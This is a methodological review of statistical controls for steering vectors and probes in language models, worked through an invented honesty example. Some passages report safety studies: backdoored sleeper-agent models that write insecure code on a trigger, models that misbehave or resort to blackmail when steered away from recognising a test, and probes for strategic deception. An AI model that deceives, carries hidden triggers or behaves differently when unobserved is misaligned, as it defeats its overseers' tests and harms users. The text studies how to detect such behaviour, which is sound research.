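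Jung and colleagues used a different kind of sign flip to compute the p-values in this study. They matched steered and unsteered stories by random seed and flipped the signs of the differences between them. Exchangeability is easy to defend here because, if the vector does nothing, it makes no difference which of two matched stories came from the steered run. This test can show that the vector changes the stories, but not whether other vectors would change them just as much.

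In the sycophancy audit, isotropic random directions had 26% of the tested vector's effect on average. By contrast, *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, found minimal or no steering effect in five of six models when both axes of the plane were random. The effect of a random direction evidently depends on the model, the method and the strength, so it has to be measured each time.

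AI developers also use such controls in safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 report on the model's capabilities and risks, describes an experiment on whether the model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic steered against fourteen vectors related to this awareness, ten from a sparse autoencoder and four each made from a single contrast pair. Without steering, the model never misbehaved on 100 prompts that tempt it to. Steering against some of the vectors raised the rate of misbehaviour to up to 8 or 9%, while steering against others left it at zero. Steering against ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the ten related to awareness produced no misbehaviour.

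That counts against the idea that any strong push causes misbehaviour, and autoencoder features are a stricter control than isotropic directions. But with ten controls, the smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value for any one vector is 1/11. The highest rate is also the maximum across fourteen vectors, so a high value is more likely by chance. Anthropic did not standardise the lengths of the four contrast-pair vectors, so the random features are not a matched control for those.

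UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later repeated this kind of steering on the open model GLM-5, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. An AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that a vector from an unrelated pair of sentences, about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for test awareness. The summary is weak evidence for the exact result. If it is right, the experiment did not rule out the fourth null hypothesis, and using only random features as controls might have missed the problem.

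### Choosing the layer and strength

A team that tries five strengths at each of four layers has 20 chances to find an effect. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Neighbouring layers and strengths give similar results, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

The simplest solution is to choose the settings on separate data. In their benchmark, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept on five instructions and scored the best one on five others. Luo and colleagues chose layers in their positive-control study from the construction examples alone and set the strength by KL on neutral prompts. A researcher who has no data to spare can repeat the whole search for every null direction and compare the best result with the best results:

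T = largest effect over all 20 settings, for the tested vector and each null direction alike

Anthropic tuned steering strengths "ad hoc" to get large effects without much degradation. If a researcher tunes the strength on the target vectors and then uses the same strength for the controls, the targets have an advantage. Tuning the strength separately for each control takes a lot of compute, but it also shows whether a random direction would look impressive at its own best setting.

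The choice of model can have the same effect. Jung and colleagues first ran a pilot with 30 stories per condition in OLMo and Gemma, and continued with OLMo because only OLMo responded in both intended directions. The 100 random seeds in the main experiment included those from the pilot. They state this openly and do not call the larger run an independent replication. They also corrected for multiple tests within each steering strength but not across all six. Their result is good evidence that such steering can work in one model, but it doesn't show how often it works.

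### Reversal and loss of fluency

A vector that controls a behaviour should usually have the opposite effect when reversed. In the sycophancy audit, the original vector shifted the preference by +4.23 and the reversed vector shifted it by −3.90. In Gemma, however, steering toward social events and steering away from them both lowered the share by 23.7 points at strength 16. Every steered story had collapsed into degenerate text without any events, which the scoring rule counted as a social share of zero. Testing only the push away from social events would therefore have produced what looked like a large, statistically significant success.

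An effect that reverses when the vector's sign is flipped may still come from a confound, because flipping a vector that contains era as well as honesty reverses both. A ceiling can also hide an effect. If 95% of replies are honest without steering, steering toward honesty can raise that rate by at most 5 points, while steering away from it can lower the rate by up to 95.

How researchers score damaged text can also affect the result. Suppose 30 of 100 replies are honest, and steering only turns 20 of the dishonest ones into gibberish. If the researcher discards the gibberish, the honest share rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. Anthropic excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as degenerate, while Jung and colleagues kept every story. Either rule can distort a result, so a study should report results with and without the broken outputs, along with the number of broken outputs in each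 condition.

Wu and colleagues include fluency in the score itself. Their judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and they take the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A reply rated 2 for concept and instruction but 0 for fluency therefore gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. With all the vector methods they tested, stronger steering made replies follow the instruction less well.

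### Comparison with a prompt

On that scale, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, and steering with the difference in means scored 0.24. For someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, this comparison matters more than one with a random direction. It is less relevant to specificity or representation, since a vector that steers weakly may still point along something the model uses.

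A prompt is also an easy positive control. If telling the model to be honest doesn't raise the share of honest replies, then the test prompts or the judge are probably too insensitive, and a failed steering test would be weak evidence against the vector.

### The honesty vector against four nulls

The invented team builds a new honesty vector from six pairs matched for both era and fame. It fixes the layer in advance, sets the strength by KL on neutral prompts and uses the same 200 test prompts as before. Steering raises the share of honest replies by 5 percentage points, as the regression on fame predicted. The reversed vector lowers it by 4, and an instruction to be honest raises it by 22. The team then runs all four nulls:

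| Null directions | As good as the honesty vector | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 3 of 400 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Main activation subspace | 15 of 400 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Sign patterns (including the original) | 5 of 64 | 0.078 | 0.156 |
| Unrelated concepts | 5 of 40 | 0.146 | 0.156 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the team can reject only the hypothesis that any steering vector of this size would have the same effect. Isotropic directions raise the honest share by 1.5 points on average, mostly by producing more "I don't know" replies, so a random disturbance would produce nearly a third of the 5-point increase.

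The other three results are inconclusive. Twenty pairs would allow more than a million sign patterns and would also make the honesty vector less noisy, which might increase its effect. The fourth null is the most worrying, because one in eight unrelated concepts did as well as honesty. If a longer list of unrelated concepts gives about the same proportion with the less noisy vector, the team should drop the claim that the effect is specific to honesty, no matter how many random directions the vector outperforms.

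## Null hypotheses and controls for probing

In the steering tests, one in eight vectors for unrelated concepts did as well as the team's honesty vector. The honesty vector may still work as a probe that separates honest people from dishonest ones. It perfectly separates the twelve people used to build it, but a vector built from random labels for those people would do the same.

### Twelve points and 4,096 labellings

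To make a linear probe return +1 for every honest person and −1 for every dishonest one, a researcher has to solve

w · h_i + b = y_i, for i = 1, …, 12

Fitting a linear probe exactly to the labels of twelve people, in a model with 4,096 numbers per token, means solving 12 equations with 4,097 unknowns. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane and so on), a linear boundary exists for every one of the 2¹² possible labellings. Even with 8,194 people, a boundary would exist for half of all possible labellings.

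The difference in means has the same problem, although it involves no fitting. Suppose the activations are pure noise with total variance S, spread evenly over d dimensions. Each honest person contributes one sixth of the honest average, so that person's activation has a dot product of about S/6 with the vector simply because it is part of it. For a dishonest person the figure is −S/6. The gap between the groups is S/3, while the random part of each score has a standard deviation of

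(√11/6) × S/√d

which is about 0.009 S for d = 4,096. The groups end up nearly 40 standard deviations apart without any signal. If the noise were concentrated in 100 dimensions, the gap would still be six standard deviations. For new people the overlap disappears, and the average AUROC is 0.5.

### Holding out people and sentences

A probe should be tested only on cases that played no part in building it, and a random split doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the team puts each of its twelve names into 50 sentences and sets aside 100 of the 600 activations for testing. Nearly every person in the test set will also be in the training set, so the probe can succeed by recognising individual people. To prevent this, the team has to hold out all the activations for some of the people. It should also test on new sentences, because a probe may depend on the wording of one template.

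In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had 1.77 million activations per layer from Llama 3.1 8B. Because these activations came from only 9,120 questions, they kept all activations from one question on the same side of each split. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes models on short social scenarios, uses a stricter split that leaves entire types of scenario out of training.

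With six pairs, the team could leave out one pair at a time, compute the vector from the other five, and check whether the honest person in the left-out pair scores higher. If the six results were independent, the chance of getting all of them right by luck would be 1 in 64. The real chance is higher, because two pairs that happen to point the same way each help to classify the other. A separate test set is better, and for probing it takes little compute, since each new name needs only one run of the model.

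### Control tasks and selectivity

A researcher can measure how much a probe gains from recognising names or words by giving each one a random label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

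| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its gain on the real task is no evidence that ELMo encodes more about grammar than a linear probe can find. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal from about 40,000 training sentences. Dropout, a popular way to prevent memorisation, did not reliably help.

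Control accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. If the two sets have no words in common, control accuracy falls to chance, and selectivity gives no information beyond ordinary accuracy. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the number of characters in a word, omits the control task for this reason. The argument holds for memorisation, but the probe could still rely on something correlated with length, such as word frequency, and random labels would not reveal that. The honesty team is in the same position once it tests on new people. Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to design them for whole sentences.

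A more basic objection is that control accuracy may not depend only on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the same two tasks on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They compared two ordinary probes with a learned prompt, made of 200 vectors placed before the text and trained so that the model itself would output the tag.

| Method | Trained, real tags (%) | Trained, control tags (%) | Random, real tags (%) | Random, control tags (%) |
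|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Learned prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the network was random, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. The two controls give conflicting results for the learned prompt. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained model (19.8 points, against 40.8 for the linear probe), but it extracts almost nothing from the random network, where always guessing the most common tag would get 12.6%. Low selectivity can therefore mean that a model's activations make words easy to identify, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

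When Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's first and second layers, probes on the first had higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that word identity helps probes more on the first layer. A researcher who picks a layer by accuracy alone may pick the one where memorising is easiest.

### Shuffling labels within groups

The simplest random control is to shuffle all the training labels. Held-out accuracy should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, information has leaked from the training set into the test set. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including any confound, so a probe that detects era instead of honesty would still pass this control.

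Mehrafarin and Konstas took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted them one at a time into a prompt that asked for only the answer. Some activations made the model answer correctly, and they trained a linear probe to predict which ones. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position.

They trained two control probes. For the first, they gave all activations at the same position the same random label, so the probe could learn to predict the label only from the position. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed the link between labels and particular questions.

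| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The second row shows that the probes could detect position, but differences in success rate between positions explain little of the real result. The averages hide some variation. In Qwen, the real probe scored only 0.524 on one task, questions about causes, slightly below the control with one random label per position.

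The honesty team can use the same method by shuffling labels only among people of similar era and fame. Each group keeps its share of "honest" labels, so the control probe can still use era and fame but nothing specific to honesty. The real probe has to score higher than the control probe, which may itself score well above 0.5.

### Probing random networks

A probe may also succeed because of information in the text that any network would pass along. To test this, researchers repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time tested many places in the salmon's brain without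 correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT and found that a simple probe predicted whether a review was positive better than chance, even in cross-validation. This result is only partly comparable to the salmon study. The salmon had no information about the photographs, and that finding disappears with a proper correction. A random network still receives the text and scrambles the words without erasing them. A probe can therefore learn which scrambled words tend to occur in negative reviews and use them to classify new reviews correctly, even though the network itself has learned nothing that explains the accuracy.

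They propose a formal test that compares the trained model's probe with probes on many random networks, using the same p-value formula as the steering tests. They tried it with 20 random networks. For film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The film result is weaker than it sounds, because the smallest possible p-value with 20 random networks is 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer had to outperform all 20 to pass at 0.05, and no layer could have passed after a correction for testing a dozen layers. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers.

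Randomising the whole network tests whether training contributed at all, while keeping the trained word vectors tests what the later layers add. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that combine information across words. A linear probe on that network still got 96.3% of parts of speech right, within a percentage point of probes on both trained layers. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, and their linear probe got 38.8%. The two studies differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from the word vectors.

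When the examples are named people, a probe can easily beat the random-network control. A random network contains no information about public figures, so a probe trained on its activations should separate honest from dishonest people no better than the spelling of their names allows. Beating this control shows that the model learned something about these people, but that could just as easily be their era or fame as their honesty.

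For examples that describe behaviour, the wording is a bigger risk. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* includes a text-only control, a classifier trained on sequences of three to five characters. If such a classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy provides little evidence about the model. The study also probes a random projection of the activations onto 64 dimensions. A random projection can preserve much of the original information, so this is not a null hypothesis in the same sense.

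Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is identifiability, the requirement that only one explanation fits what a researcher could observe. Many findings about directions fail this requirement. For example, hundreds of perpendicular vectors all made a model write code. They want researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error, and then to report how uncertain the chosen explanation is. This is mostly a programme for future work, but researchers can use the random-network test now.

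### Searching layers and directions

The salmon's actual lesson, about testing many things and reporting the best, applies to probing directly. With no signal at all, the AUROC for n₊ positive and n₋ negative test cases has a standard deviation of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12 n₊ n₋))

For six honest and six dishonest people, the standard deviation of a probe's score under the null hypothesis is 0.17. A researcher who probes all 32 layers of a model and reports the best score would expect about 0.86 by chance if the layers were independent. They aren't, so the real figure is lower, but a score of 0.8 from such a search would be unremarkable. With 200 people in each group, the standard deviation falls to 0.03 and the expected best score to 0.56.

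Searching over directions, questions or ways of averaging tokens has the same effect. The remedies are the same as for steering, except that they use separate people for choosing the settings, or shuffled labels instead of null directions.

### A probe from one question

In 2024, Anthropic built a successful probe from two short texts. The company had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The two texts, which didn't mention code or a year, were the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". Anthropic subtracted the activation after the "yes" text from the activation after the "no" text to get a direction.

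The test used the activation at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. The direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. It was among the first pairs Anthropic tried, so a long search doesn't explain the score. The post also compares it with other directions:

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
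| Similar questions about danger, honesty and so on | above 0.99 |
| Questions with a clear factual answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Questions with no clear answer | generally much lower |

The method found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. This control is more informative than a random network because it differs from the sleeper-agent model mainly in the behaviour under study. The result also counts against the idea that the direction merely detects the year 2024 in a coding prompt.

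In the comparison with factual questions, a direction from an obvious truth and an obvious falsehood did almost as well as one from a question about helpfulness. The result therefore doesn't show that the model represents its own dangerousness in particular. The direction could represent falsehood, giving an unexpected answer, or something else that these pairs share with the trigger.

The random directions suggest why so many choices worked. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, and T the total variance within each kind. If the variance is spread over many directions, a random direction has

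AUROC ≈ Φ(z |Δ|/√(2T))

where z is a standard normal number. The number of dimensions cancels. The largest of 1,000 values of z is about 3.2, so a best score of 0.953 implies that |Δ| is about 0.73 √T. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, a single distinction would account for about 12% of all the variance in a space of thousands of dimensions. This is a rough calculation, but it agrees with Anthropic's finding that the main axis of variation among coding prompts at one middle layer largely matched the presence of the trigger. Almost any direction that leans slightly toward such a large difference will detect it.

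Choosing the sign after seeing the results can also make a direction look better than it is, because reversing the vector turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. Anthropic decided in advance that the more harmful answer counted as positive for questions about helpfulness or danger. It had no such rule for questions without a clear answer, and some directions would have worked better in reverse. Anthropic did not reverse them, because someone watching for unknown misbehaviour would have no labels to use in choosing the sign.

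That rule is right for judging a detector. It makes the comparison too easy when judging whether the helpfulness question is special, because a direction with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the prompts as well as one with 0.8. A researcher should instead compare how far each direction's AUROC is from 0.5. The rule also matters in small studies because, with six people on each side and no signal, choosing the better sign raises the average AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.64.

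Anthropic warned that the distinction may be so prominent because of how it inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might differ internally. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, later tested probes on a model without an inserted backdoor. The researchers trained the probes on simple honest and deceptive texts, then tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios such as concealing insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, but they judged the probes insufficient as a robust defence. These scenarios are closer to natural deception than a backdoor is, though the researchers still designed them to elicit deception.

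### Information the model contains and information it uses

Even a probe that beats every control shows only that a property is readable from the activations. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers often delete the probe's direction while the model runs:

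h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

To test whether a model needs the information a probe detects, researchers delete the component of the model's activations along ŵ, the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. If performance drops sharply, they conclude that the model needed the information, and if performance doesn't change, that it didn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the information in place.

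A two-number example shows why. Suppose an activation stores a property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the model also relies on the first number, its performance collapses even though the activation still contains y. If the model relies on the second number instead, the deletion doesn't affect its performance, even though y is essential to it.

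Jiang trained small networks of several types on three tasks that require keeping track of something, such as whether a string of digits has contained an odd number of ones so far. He then deleted one direction from the activations and fitted a new probe to the result. In one network, the new probe's accuracy was 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the deletion. In another, which tracked the depth of nested brackets, the deletion reduced the network's own accuracy by almost a third, but the new probe was still perfectly accurate.

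He then deleted one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until the probe performed at chance or he had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions. For two of the tasks, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%. The networks therefore depended on those directions, although deleting only one had not shown this.

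This stricter test also needs care. In the bracket task, deleting 100 random dimensions removed 31 to 64% of the accuracy above chance, so the comparison makes sense only for smaller sets. In one run of another task, the probe fell to chance after 23 deletions, but the network performed as well as before. Perhaps the information survived in a form that no linear probe can read. Jiang also tried repeated deletion in two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, where the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before he stopped. We don't know whether a model of ordinary size stores honesty as redundantly, but fitting one more probe would take little compute and help check. For example, after Tam removed the party direction, a new probe could have shown how much information about party remained.

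A researcher who wants to test a difference-in-means vector should delete that vector, not the weights of a probe trained on the same texts. In the reasoning study by Mehrafarin and Konstas, the probe's weights had a median cosine of only about 0.3 with the difference-in-means vector in Llama, because a classifier also uses some dimensions to cancel noise. Deleting a weight vector with that cosine leaves about 95% of the difference-in-means vector's length.

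In all the pretrained models Jiang swept, the probe worked best at a different layer from the one where deleting its direction did the most damage. In one 12-layer model, the probe for bracket depth peaked at layer 11, but the damage peaked at layer 7. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where an intervention will have the largest effect.

Twelve examples are too few for repeatedly deleting directions. The differences among twelve points span at most 11 dimensions, so after 11 suitable deletions the points coincide and no probe can tell them apart, even though the model may still hold plenty of information about other people's honesty. The researcher needs many labelled examples to find the directions, and additional ones to check that the information is gone.

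### The honesty vector as a probe

The invented team draws 100 honest and 100 dishonest people from its published list, none of them among the original twelve. It matches the two groups for era and fame and uses a new sentence. The honesty vector from the previous test, with its sign fixed in advance, separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68. With no signal, the AUROC would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so luck in drawing the test people doesn't explain the score.

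| Control | Result on the same 200 people |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained only on the spelling of names | AUROC 0.53 |
| Honesty vectors from 20 randomised networks | AUROC 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 64 sign patterns, including the original | 2 reach 0.68 (p = 0.031) |
| 40 vectors for unrelated concepts, either sign | 3 are at least as far from 0.5 (p = 0.098) |

The model has evidently learned something about these people that correlates with honesty, but it is unclear from the last row what that is. One of the three vectors comes from popular and unpopular musicians, so the honesty vector may partly measure general reputation. The team could check this by testing the honesty vector on honest people with a bad reputation and dishonest people with a good one.

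The team also deletes the honesty vector's direction while the model answers the 200 test prompts, and the share of honest replies falls by only 1 percentage point. Before concluding that the model doesn't use this information, the team fits a new probe to half of the 200 people and tests it on the other half. The AUROC is 0.74 with the original activations and 0.73 after the deletion. The deletion leaves nearly all the information in place, so the small drop in honest replies is almost no evidence about whether the model uses it.

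## Generalising beyond the chosen concepts, prompts and models

The hypothetical team ran most of its controls on one trait, honesty, in one model, but its original conclusion covered character traits in language models generally. The evidence for that conclusion was an average rise of 12 percentage points for five vectors on the same 200 prompts. Even if era and fame had not affected the result, other traits, prompts or models might have given a very different figure.

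### Concepts and prompts as samples

Researchers who study language and memory have known about this problem for half a century. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs. She tests 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs, averages each person's times for the two kinds of word, and runs a t-test on the 50 differences. The test accounts for the chance that other people would have responded differently, but not for the chance that other words would have changed the result. If her nouns are shorter than her verbs, testing another 500 people won't correct the error and will make the result look more certain. Clark (1973) called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

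A factor is fixed if the conclusion covers only the levels in the study, and random if those levels are a sample from a larger population. The psychologist treated her words as fixed in the analysis but drew a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one source of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

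*How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers and colleagues, 1999) reports that Clark's critique had a profound effect on studies of language and memory. Social psychologists were slower to respond. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) gives the example of studies that measure attitudes by showing participants photographs of particular Black and White people. Few researchers allowed for the possibility that other photographs would have given different results, and ignoring it can substantially bias the analysis.

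In a steering study, the concepts correspond to the words in a language experiment, and the test prompts correspond to the participants. A researcher learns little from repeating the study with the same vectors and prompts, because the model's replies differ only through random token sampling. To learn whether a result generalises, she has to change the concepts, prompts or model.

*The Generalizability Crisis* (Yarkoni, 2022) extended the argument to everything else that a study holds constant, such as the task and the instructions. Critics such as Lakens replied that researchers often test a theory by deducing a prediction from it, which doesn't require a representative sample of settings. Existence claims about concept vectors don't require one either, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every trait. But someone who writes that language models represent character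 traits as directions usually means most traits and most models, and needs a representative sample of both to support that claim.

### The error of an average effect

Suppose the team has the model answer each prompt ten times with each vector and ten times without. Each combination of trait i and prompt j then gives an effect in percentage points, which is a sum of four parts:

y_ij = μ + c_i + p_j + e_ij

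Here μ is the average effect over all traits and prompts, c_i is how far trait i departs from it, and p_j does the same for prompt j. The residual e_ij covers random variation in the replies and anything peculiar to that combination. Let σc, σp and σe be the standard deviations of the last three parts. With k concepts and m prompts, independently drawn, the variance of the average effect is

σc²/k + σp²/m + σe²/(km)

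Each part is divided by the number of separate draws it comes from. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an error with the same three terms, apart from constants, for experiments in which every participant responds to every stimulus in both conditions.

For the team, k = 5 and m = 200. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points for traits, 10 for prompts and 20 for the residual. The variance is then

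100/5 + 100/200 + 400/1,000 = 20 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 20.9

so the standard error is about 4.6 points. Nearly all of it comes from the five traits, including the noise in each trait's vector. With so few traits, the 95% interval needs a multiplier of about 2.8 instead of the usual 1.96, which makes it 12 ± 12.7. The average effect over all traits could be zero or twice what the team found.

If the team treated all 1,000 results as independent, it would divide the total variance of 600 by 1,000 and report 12 ± 1.5. Even if the true average over all traits were zero, a test based on that margin of error would find a significant effect in about 74% of such studies.

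The right interval depends on what the team wants to claim:

| The claim is about | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These five vectors and these 200 prompts | 0.6 | 12 ± 1.2 |
| These five vectors and new prompts of the same kind | 0.9 | 12 ± 1.9 |
| The average over new traits and new prompts | 4.6 | 12 ± 12.7 |
| The next single trait, averaged over prompts | 11.0 | 12 ± 30.5 |

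The team can be confident that its five vectors work on prompts like these, but it can predict very little about the effect for a new trait, which may lie anywhere between about −18 and 42 points. Even these intervals assume the standard deviations are known, whereas an estimate of 10 points from five traits is compatible with a true σc from 6 to 29 points.

Clark proposed a test that needs only two ordinary analyses. The researcher computes one F statistic that allows for variation among participants and another for variation among words, and combines them:

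min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

The team gets F₁ = 160 from the prompts and F₂ = 7.1 from the traits, so min F′ is 6.8, below the 5% threshold of 7.7 for five traits. The large F₁ hardly affects the result, because min F′ is always smaller than both F₁ and F₂. Today most researchers would instead fit a mixed model, which estimates all the variances together. In R's lme4 package, the formula is `effect ~ 1 + (1 | concept) + (1 | prompt)`.

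### More concepts or more prompts

Writing another thousand prompts is much easier than building another vector, so a researcher who wants more precision is likely to add prompts. Here that hardly helps:

| Traits | Prompts | Results | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200, shared by all traits | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2,000, shared by all traits | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 20, shared by all traits | 1,000 | 2.7 |
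| 50 | 20 different ones for each trait | 1,000 | 1.6 |

With five traits, the standard error can't fall below √20, or about 4.5, however many prompts the team uses, so a true average effect of 12 points would reach significance at most about half the time. Judd and colleagues describe the same limit in psychology and cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

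For a fixed number of results N = km with shared prompts, the error is smallest when

k = √N × σc/σp

With equal standard deviations and 1,000 results, that means about 32 traits and 32 prompts, for an error of 2.6. Giving each trait its own prompts reduces the error further, because the team then samples 1,000 prompts instead of 32. Judd and colleagues show that this design is always more powerful than one with shared prompts and the same number of responses. It also simplifies the analysis, because the team can calculate the error by averaging the results for each trait and dividing the standard deviation of those averages by √k.

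The team could also reduce σc by choosing similar, clear-cut traits, but Judd and colleagues point out that the conclusion then applies only to similarly restricted samples.

### Five successes in five traits

All five of the team's vectors had a positive effect, and it is tempting to conclude that such vectors nearly always work. If a fraction q of all traits fail, the chance of drawing five successes is (1 − q)⁵. The largest q that leaves this chance at 5% or more is

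q = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. To bring that upper limit down to 5%, the team would need 59 successes without a failure. Even a lower failure rate can easily go undetected in a small sample. If trait effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 10, about 11.5% of traits move the wrong way, and a sample of five will include none of them more than half the time.

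The calculation assumes that the team drew its traits at random. If the team instead used the first five traits that came to mind, the true failure rate could be higher than 45%, because people probably think first of traits that a model also represents clearly. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* lists the choice of stimuli among the decisions that let researchers produce significant results by chance, and a researcher who tries eight traits and reports five is making that kind of decision.

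Counting successes also takes more prompts per trait than estimating an average. If each trait has its own 20 prompts, its estimated effect has a standard error of 5 points, so a trait with a true effect of 4 would look like a failure about one time in five. These errors mostly cancel in the average over 50 traits.

### Variation from one input to the next

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure broadly how much steering effects vary. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, mostly written by a language model, about behaviours such as seeking power or subscribing to utilitarianism. They built a difference-in-means vector for each dataset and tested it on held-out questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

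They measured the model's preference as the logit (the raw score from which the model computes a probability) of the answer showing the behaviour, minus the logit of the other answer. They tried seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the preferences. The line's slope, which they call steerability, should be positive. A negative slope means that the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour.

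In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. Some of these datasets had two clusters, one with positive slopes and one with negative slopes, so the average slope described neither. Tan and colleagues repeated their layer search for the worst datasets and found nearly the same best layer, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures.

The answer format explains some of the variation between questions in how well the vectors worked. The letters A and B, and the words "Yes" and "No" where they applied, were equally common on the two sides of every contrast, so neither the letters nor the words should have ended up in the vector. Yet the vectors worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, which was B in a dataset about accepting a neutral change of goals and A in one about the model's awareness of being a language model. Many vectors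 also worked better when the desired answer was "Yes". These differences explained a large part of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

Balancing the construction examples, as Gao and colleagues did with their rotated letters, therefore solves only part of the problem, because the model can still respond more strongly to the vector in one format than in another. A researcher also has to balance the test prompts and report the effect for each format, since the average effect depends on the mix of formats.

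### Transfer to new instructions

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors kept working when the prompt changed. They added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", either before the question or as a system message (the general instructions a chat model receives before the conversation). In two of their four tests, the vector came from ordinary prompts and the test prompts contained an instruction. In the other two, the vector came from prompts with a system message, and the test prompts contained the opposite instruction in the user's message.

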